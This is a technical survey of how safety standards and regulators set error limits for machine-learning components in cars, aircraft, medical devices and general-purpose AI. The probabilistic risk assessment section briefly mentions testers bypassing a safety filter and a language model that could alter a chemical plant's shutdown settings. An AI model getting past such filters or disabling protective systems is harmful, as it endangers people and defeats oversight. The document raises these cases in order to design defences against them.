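Several documents now deal directly with ML components in safety-critical systems. Most call for a team to define the operating conditions, set requirements for the data, verify the model and monitor it in service. They differ more on numbers, and few explain how to derive a limit on a model's errors from the system's failure budget.

### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800

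For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers harm from random hardware errors, systematic errors and AI outputs that are not good enough. Manufacturers still have to apply ISO 26262 to conventional faults. One clause covers deriving safety requirements for AI, including the choice of metrics and thresholds, but the subclause on quantitative targets is in a different clause, on assurance arguments. This placement suggests that a measured error rate counts as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside qualitative arguments.

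Hawkins wrote the stop-sign example from the first section to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, which requires a team to trace each detailed requirement to its origin. The origin can be a safety requirement for the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of poor performance such as glare. The team must also justify why the detailed requirements are sufficient. If the component meets them only under some conditions, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. If a detector fails in dense fog, for example, those engineers can then add a safeguard or restrict where the car may drive.

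The component's three safety requirements are the same as in the AMLAS example. The one on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must report nothing in more than 99% of such frames. But the wording could also mean that only a false-detection probability above 99% breaks the requirement, so a component that was wrong in nine out of ten such frames would pass. Even under the sensible reading, a camera taking ten images a second could produce almost 360 false detections an hour. The software that tracks signs over time therefore needs its own requirement.

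As in the AMLAS example, the model then needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across the stated conditions. In fog, the component is meant to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. Tests and formal verification showed that the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. To decide whether it passes, an assessor would need to know which of the requirement's four fog settings corresponds to 0.5 and how well people see signs at that level.

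ISO lists the specification as due for revision, but the 2024 edition is still the published one. ISO has also considered splitting it into parts, but on 16 March 2026 it abandoned the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on general requirements.

### Aviation: a draft standard that stops at level C

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI. Its planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would leave the existing processes for aircraft systems, software and hardware in place and cover the ML component between them.

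SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the August 2025 draft of the standard. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and requires the model to stay fixed once in service. Developers still start with a functional hazard assessment, and can use the draft only if the component needs assurance level C, the level for major failure conditions, or lower. An alert for No Entry signs at level C or D would qualify, but a detector that steers an aircraft along taxiways by itself would not.

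The presentation describes ML safety in terms of performance at thresholds and acceptance of some error, but it also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These views are compatible only if the requirements state how many errors are acceptable. A detector that misses one image in ten can count as correct if its requirement allows that rate, so the safety of the result depends on how that rate was set. The draft leaves this to system-level requirements.

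The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and missed its June 2026 publication target. In late October, EUROCAE's committee page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so the first teams to apply the standard may have to work without them.

### EASA's nine steps from metrics to failure probability

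EASA has published the most detailed account of how a model's performance relates to a safety assessment. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, is guidance rather than law. It asks applicants to choose metrics that let them conservatively estimate the probability of each failure mode, and gives nine steps as one possible way to do this. The right-hand column applies the steps to Pai's sign detector, using invented test results.

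| Step | Sign detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the inputs, outputs and surrounding processing | Camera images go in, and conventional software confirms a sign after six detections in 12 images |
| 2. Identify failure modes | The component misses a sign |
| 3. Choose metrics and provisional thresholds | Recall of at least 0.9 |
| 4. Translate the metrics into a failure probability | A recall of 0.92 in testing means that the model misses 8% of images |
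| 5. Estimate how much worse the model could be on new data, and add a margin | With 10,000 independent test images, the margin is two percentage points |
| 6. Recalculate the failure probability with the margin | The model misses at most 10% of images |
| 7. Work out the effect of later processing | The component misses one sign in 20,000, if misses are independent |
| 8. Study the conditions in which errors are common | Low sun behind the sign |
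| 9. Derive the safety requirements | Limits on missed signs, and restrictions on use in low sun |

The margin in step 5 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai also uses:

> margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) = √(7.6 / 20,000) ≈ 0.02

Here n is the number of test images and δ is 0.001, as in Pai's calculation. If the margin is too large to be useful, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's design.

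The earlier problem of clustered misses recurs at step 7. A correlation of 0.1 between images would raise the failure probability to 41 times the budget. An engineer must calculate the effect of later processing, but the nine steps don't specify how to treat errors that persist from one image to the next. EASA does warn that its error estimates are averages, and acknowledges that connecting probability in ML with safety analysis is difficult. For redundant components, it asks applicants to check that the errors are uncorrelated, a check that the object detectors in the earlier experiments would have failed.

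Applicants also have to identify which sources of uncertainty more data can reduce. More data can fill gaps in the training set, such as a lack of night-time images, but some sensor noise will remain, so its effect belongs in the safety assessment. If the component might receive inputs from outside its operational design domain, the system has to detect them and stay safe.

Some of this evidence is hard to produce. EASA, for example, demands evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Ten conditions with five bands each would produce 5¹⁰ boxes, or nearly ten million. A hundred images per box would require almost a billion images.

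EASA also wants applicants to decide before a system enters service what they will measure, over what period, and which values should prompt action. For the sign detector, an operator could count missed signs each month and compare the rate with the limit of one in 5,000. The comparison would also test the assumption about correlation, because the count includes misses that occur in clusters.

Like the draft standard, Issue 02 excludes components that need level A or B. It also forbids lowering the assurance level of individual items inside an ML component. EASA intends to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

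### EASA's newer proposals and the FAA's case-by-case approach

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the person overseeing a system may be remote or absent.

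mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, describes a proposed "net safety benefit" that could lower the required assurance level by one, reducing how strictly developers have to work. It would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. An overall benefit to safety doesn't make any particular failure rarer, so a team using this option would still need to know how often its component fails.

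EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote the specifications in response to the EU's AI Act and hopes they will eventually support AI in every area of aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second notice was due in 2026.

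The FAA has instead started with individual projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose level D to work out what evidence to require without much risk to flights. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved this way of showing compliance. The network had to meet the same assurance requirements as conventional software.

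### A requirement that leaves no room for error

Some aviation components can avoid error thresholds. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work with simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They require the system's output to match the original table of advice for every state the table contains.

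The networks are first trained on the whole table, and their answers are then compared with the correct ones. A small second table, the safety net, stores every state that a network gets wrong. In flight, the system would look in the safety net first and use the network only if the state isn't there. In the best designs, the networks are right for at least 97% of states and the safety net supplies the rest, so together they cover all 38.6 million states across the horizontal and vertical systems. These designs shrink the horizontal system almost a thousandfold and the vertical one more than tenfold.

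This approach works only where a full table already specifies the right answer. The guarantee also covers only the states in the table, while real aircraft will usually be in states between them. And because wrong advice could be catastrophic, the limit at level C could still exclude such a system even if it reproduces the table exactly.

### Guidance across industries and for medical devices

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies to AI in any industry. As a technical report, it gives advice and sets no requirements. It sorts AI by its role, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on one. It also sorts the technology into three classes, depending on whether existing safety standards are enough, additional methods can fill the gap, or no adequate methods are known. A network that triggers emergency braking has the most demanding role and would normally need additional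 methods. These classifications help a team decide how much extra evidence to collect, but they do not set a permitted miss rate.

ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, TS 22440, to turn this advice into requirements that work alongside IEC 61508. Its three planned parts cover requirements, guidance and examples.

In 2023, the US standards organisation AAMI and the British BSI published joint guidance on applying ISO 14971 to ML in medical devices. It keeps the standard's process for managing risk and adds hazards to look for, such as biased data, users who trust the output too much, and models that change after release. The manufacturer still decides which risks are acceptable. If an algorithm misses 3% of tumours, for example, the guidance can help the manufacturer identify whose tumours it is likely to miss, but the manufacturer has to justify accepting that miss rate.

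The US medical regulator, the FDA, does ask for numerical limits when a manufacturer seeks advance approval to retrain a model. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A plan might require the updated model to detect at least 95% of tumours in every age group. The manufacturer proposes these limits, so their quality again depends on how it derived them.

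### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk much as safety engineers do, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it also counts harm to fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk AI systems must manage risk throughout a system's life by identifying foreseeable risks, estimating them, reducing them and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose before testing the system against them.

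The Act therefore requires a threshold but does not set one or give a method for deriving it. The provider of a pedestrian detector could choose a recall of 93% or 99.9%. The provider must make the remaining risk acceptable, which should rule out careless choices, but the Act leaves the provider and the assessor to agree on what "acceptable" means.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. For cars and aircraft, it requires EU lawmakers to take the duties into account when they write rules for those sectors. NPA 2025-07 is intended to do this for aviation.

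The requirements for AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting these standards, which cover areas including risk management, data quality, and accuracy and robustness. Once the EU formally lists a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until then, each provider has to make its own argument that it complies.

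### Process, numbers or a safety case

Regulators disagree about what should carry the most weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA has described six characteristics of a model that it expects applicants to cover with requirements and evidence:

- how closely its output agrees with the expected output
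- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its results
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

EASA's reservations about ED-324 are mainly practical. The agency needs the document in time for its own rules, and wants it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft and to reflect experience from real projects.

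The case for process requirements comes from conventional software, where failures are too rare to measure. It is weaker for ML, because a carefully developed detector can still miss 7% of pedestrians, and only measurement would reveal that. But measurement alone can't show that the test data were representative or that nobody trained the model on them, so evidence about the process is still needed.

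*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for numerical limits in AI regulation and points to aviation's failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour as proof that such limits are possible for complex systems. The comparison is misleading because DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software.

Numerical limits are more useful at the levels that aviation authorities currently accept for ML. If a component could use the whole limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure, showing compliance would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would accumulate in 300 days. The component's actual share of the limit would be smaller, so it would need more hours. The same calculation for a catastrophic failure gives three billion hours. Capping ML at level C therefore keeps it mostly to functions for which direct evidence is at least conceivable.

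A safety case, as in ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, can combine measurements of how often the model fails with process records that show why those measurements are trustworthy. However, a well-organised argument can still contain a number that nobody has derived. In the stop-sign example, the argument links every requirement to the next, but a mean average precision of 0.90 does not ensure detection in 95% of frames.

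### From a failure budget to a model threshold

The documents differ in how much help they give with that derivation.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Help with deriving a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, due for revision | Covers derivation and thresholds, but Hawkins's example omits the calculation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Expects performance requirements from the system level |
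| EASA Concept Paper | Issue 02 published, Issue 03 proposed | Issue 02 gives nine steps but no method for persistent errors |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Classifies uses of AI, without a numerical method |
| AAMI and BSI guidance on medical ML | Published in 2023 | Leaves acceptable error rates to the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Requires thresholds defined in advance, without a method |

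None of EASA's nine steps is specific to aircraft, so a car maker could use them to do the calculation missing from the stop-sign example. If the failure budget allows one missed sign per 1,000 miles, and the car meets 100 signs in that distance, it may miss 1% of them. At 30 mph, the car takes six seconds to cover the last 80 metres, which gives 60 frames at ten frames a second. Suppose the car must detect the sign in at least 30 of those frames.

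If misses were independent from frame to frame, a recall of about 64% would be enough, and the required 95% would be much stricter than necessary. If the model detected each sign in every frame or in none, it would need a recall of 99%, and at 95% it would miss five signs per 1,000 miles, five times the number allowed. To choose a threshold between 64% and 99%, the team would have to measure how misses cluster on real approaches to stop signs.

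## Requirements for end-to-end driving models and language models

Engineers can check a recall threshold for stop signs only if some part of the car reports stop signs. In an end-to-end driving model, one network turns camera images directly into steering commands or a planned path, so it may not report stop signs at all. A language model produces readable text, but it can answer the same question in many acceptable ways and many dangerous ones. Engineers can still start from a hazard and a failure budget for both kinds of model, but they have to set the limit on a measure other than detection recall.

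### Limits on driving behaviour

Developers like end-to-end models because they can train the whole network to drive well, instead of training perception and planning separately and letting their errors compound. But safety engineers can no longer divide the failure budget between perception and driving policy. In the earlier example of a driverless car, an end-to-end network could fail to brake for at most 8 in a million pedestrians on a collision course, and that limit would cover everything between the image and the brake command. Showing with 95% confidence that the network meets this limit would take about 375,000 encounters without a failure. The team would have to drive or simulate these encounters, because a recording can't show what the camera would have seen if the car had steered differently.

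As Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher note in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), some newer end-to-end models still expose intermediate results. If these include a list of detected pedestrians, a team can set a recall threshold for it. However, the network may also steer by other internal signals, so it could list a pedestrian and still not brake. The team therefore needs a second limit:

> P(no braking) ≤ P(pedestrian not listed) + P(no braking, given that the pedestrian is listed)

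*UniSTPA* (2025) extends STPA, a hazard analysis method, to a driving model's internal layers and to its whole life cycle, from data collection to deployment. In a case study of automated highway driving, the analysis traced hazards to data quality, network architecture and training objectives. Engineers can turn a data problem into a checkable requirement fairly easily, but doing the same for a flaw in an internal layer is harder because nobody has specified what that layer should output.

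Another option is an independent checker. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, found that most public papers report better benchmark results and few offer formal guarantees. According to the review, practical systems will probably need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the network's plans while the car is driving. But a checker's coverage can fall when developers retrain the network, as it did in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues. The checker also needs its own sensing, because it can't catch a pedestrian the network missed if it relies on the network's list of detected objects.

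### From lane width to a steering limit

Ghalan and colleagues replaced the recall threshold with a limit on steering error. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car at a constant 32 km/h. The car is 2.16 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, which leaves 0.67 metres on each side. If a steering error persists, the car's sideways offset grows with the square of time:

> offset = v² × T² × steering error / (2 × L)

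Here v is the speed (8.94 m/s), T is how long the error lasts and L is the distance between the axles (3.0 m). With T at 1.85 seconds, the car stays in its lane if the steering error is at most 0.84 degrees. At twice the speed, the limit would be 0.21 degrees.

The researchers chose T by finding the steering error at which the car began to leave its lane on a simulated highway. They used the same value for a second road with tighter corners, so the results from that road are the better test of the method.

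At each of 133 points on the second road, the simulator produced a clear image and the same view in fog, at night or in low sun. Blending the two gives every strength of the disturbance:

> image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

Verification software then calculated how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value at any strength. A network passed if the average change along the road could not exceed 0.84 degrees, even if the strength varied from point to point in the worst possible way. Verification took a few minutes per case. Larger networks require more computation, and the largest one verified had about 102,000 units.

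| Training images | Condition | Simulated laps on the second road | Largest offset | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog, night and low sun | Left the lane in all three | Over 0.67 m | Failed all three |
| All four conditions | Fog | Stayed in the lane | 0.59 m | Failed |
| All four conditions | Night | Stayed in the lane | 0.30 m | Failed |
| All four conditions | Low sun | Stayed in the lane | 0.67 m | Passed |

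The check agreed with the laps in all six comparisons on the highway and in four of six on the second road. In the other two, the check was more cautious because it allowed for fog or darkness that varies along the road, and the laps did not.

The only network that passed on the second road used all of its available margin. The check measures only the change from the network's own clear-weather steering, which already took the car up to 0.40 metres off centre. Subtracting this 0.40 metres from the 0.67 metres would reduce the permitted steering error to about 0.34 degrees.

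Averaging over the whole road also hides clustered errors. Suppose the steering is wrong by ten times the limit at ten successive points, spanning 16 seconds, and perfect everywhere else. The average is then 75% of the limit, so the network passes. By the formula above, an uncorrected error of that size would take the car out of its lane in 0.6 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging networks by their worst single image, but this rejected some that drove well. An average over a few seconds would reflect the hazard better than either the worst image or the whole-road average.

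The results for fog are harder to interpret. When the network was trained only on clear images, the car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, although the average steering change at that strength was just 69% of the limit. The network failed the check because the change reached 101% of the limit in a blend with 41% fog. Ghalan and colleagues regard this as a failure hidden between test cases. But no laps were driven in 41% fog. The check was right to fail the network, but it did so because of the 41% blend and underestimated the effect of full-strength fog. The researchers plan to test intermediate strengths by driving.

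They also tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. A robustness requirement that defines fog only by how an image looks could therefore test the wrong thing.

### Open-ended answers that vary between runs

Pai's formula for failure probability counts each input as either right or wrong. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer in one run and a dangerous one in the next. The formula then needs q(x), the probability of a dangerous answer to input x:

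> P(failure) = Σ q(x) × P(x)

Suppose an assistant recommends a dangerous dose for a particular patient in 5% of runs. A single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and 20 runs still have a 36% chance of missing it. Repeated runs help to find such cases, but to estimate the overall failure rate, a team usually learns more from testing 2,000 different patients once each than from testing 100 patients 20 times each.

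Developers can remove most of the randomness by fixing the model's settings, but users will still word the same problem differently. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needs to see a doctor. Most models did about as well as the physicians on the original cases, but their advice changed with surface details in the patient description. The study measured both harmful advice and unnecessary escalation. A requirement needs to limit both, just as a requirement for a braking system needs to limit both misses and ghost braking.

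Open-ended output has no fixed list of possible errors, but a team can sometimes solve this by narrowing the output. Suppose a control-room assistant may only choose one of twelve written emergency procedures. Experts can decide which are safe in each test scenario, and the team can count dangerous choices as it would count a detector's errors. If the assistant writes free text, experts have to judge what each answer could lead an operator to do.

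### Medical errors graded by possible harm

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summaries analysed the possible harm from errors.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded AI advice on 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. They had eight language models propose actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and merged the proposals into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option on a scale from 1, if recommending it could cause severe harm, to 9, if omitting it could. The researchers then tested 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources.

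Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a requirement that limited only false or dangerous statements would miss most of them. The grading was strict, since it often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but did not state it. However, it would not count a dangerous suggestion outside the 4,249 options.

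The benchmark also includes ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. All the models did worse on these. The variants add little statistical evidence, because results for versions of the same case are correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula for correlated votes used earlier, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent cases. If a system made no severe errors on any of them, it would therefore be possible to conclude with 95% confidence only that its severe error rate is below roughly 2%.

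Having a doctor review a language model's advice is an imperfect safeguard. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those without AI. But they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems did alone. The model's own omissions are also hard to spot, because an incomplete answer can look complete.

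In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower task, in which GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of medical consultations. Two doctors checked each of 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Type of error | Share of sentences | Major errors |
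|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in the notes | 84 of 191 |
| Omission | 3.45% of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts | 286 of 1,712 |

The 370 major errors amount to 0.8 per note, even though the percentages look small. A requirement for this task should therefore set its limit per note or per patient.

In sets of 25 notes, one version of the prompt and workflow produced 72 major errors and another produced two. The prompt is therefore part of the component, and changing it calls for new tests. The better result is weak evidence because the researchers compared versions on the same small set of consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which is developing the software.

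They then graded major errors with a risk matrix modelled on medical device practice. The lowest likelihood class covers errors that occur in fewer than 1% of notes. In a health service that writes 10,000 notes a day, an error in that class could still make almost 100 notes dangerous every day. A single error in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, so a team that tests only 25 notes can't show that an error belongs in the lowest class.

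Human records provide a baseline for language models. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records for patients with acute poisoning and found that physicians made an average of 1.38 errors per record, while GPT-5.1 made 2.31. Most of the difference came from omissions, and the rates of invented content did not differ significantly.

### Disagreement about severity

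The physicians in the NOHARM study agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options, where agreement meant that their three scores were within two points of each other. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure shows that physicians agree on what to do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree on how bad an error would be.

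In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, two radiologists and a senior trainee rated the severity of 572 wrong answers as low, moderate or high. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Studies also resolve disagreements between raters in opposite ways. The NOHARM researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowered it by one class. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the more severe label when two raters differed. An error rated severe by some physicians and moderate by others would therefore be moderate in the first study and severe in the second. A limit such as "severe errors in at most 1% of cases" can be checked only if it specifies the raters, the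 scale and the rule for disagreements.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to general-purpose AI. The paper argues that the usual method of combining failure rates doesn't work for AI because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known rates, and because an AI system may change or fail in new ways.

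A team can measure the whole component, as Pai does, instead of dividing the network. But Pai's method requires a fixed model and a stable distribution of inputs. A general-purpose model may get frequent updates, and its users can give it almost any task.

The assessment has five main steps:

1. Assessors choose an aspect of the system from a structured list, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or its access to other systems.
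2. They write scenarios that lead from this aspect to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. They rate the harm on a six-level scale.
4. They estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and assign the scenario to one of nine likelihood levels, from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in 10¹².
5. A matrix converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the highest estimate stands.

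The probabilities can come from tests, operating data, theory or expert judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who bypass a safety filter in 30% of attempts. Assessors could use that rate as partial evidence for one step, but they would also need to know how often people will try to bypass the filter. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 97%.

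The invented example below is for a language model that advises the operators of a chemical plant.

| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| The model recommends opening the wrong valve at least once in a year | 0.1 to 1 |
| An operator follows the advice | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| The automatic shutdown fails | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Someone is injured | 0.1 to 1 |

Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of only ten, but their product ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ per year. If the plant's limit were 10⁻⁵, nobody could tell whether the system met it. Only the range for the shutdown has an established basis, which is the SIL 2 requirement in IEC 61508.

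Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective, hard to validate and perhaps not fully reproducible. Assessors may also rely too heavily on the examples they are given, or have incentives to report a low risk. They still argue that rough estimates with written assumptions are a better basis for decisions than calling a risk "plausible", and that estimating many risks roughly is often more useful than measuring a few precisely.

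That defence works for deciding which risks to study first, but a failure budget has to account for the total risk. The assessment's main result is the highest risk level of any scenario. A hundred separate scenarios of equal severity, each with a one-in-a-million probability, would give the same result as one of them, although together they are about 100 times as likely. The final matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order, as Cox showed for risk matrices in general.

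The plant example also assumes that the shutdown works independently of the model. If the model could change the shutdown's settings, one mistake could both cause the emergency and disable the protection. The plant's engineers can rule this out by requiring that the model have no means of changing the shutdown system. They can check this by inspecting the connections and permissions, without estimating how often the model gives bad advice.
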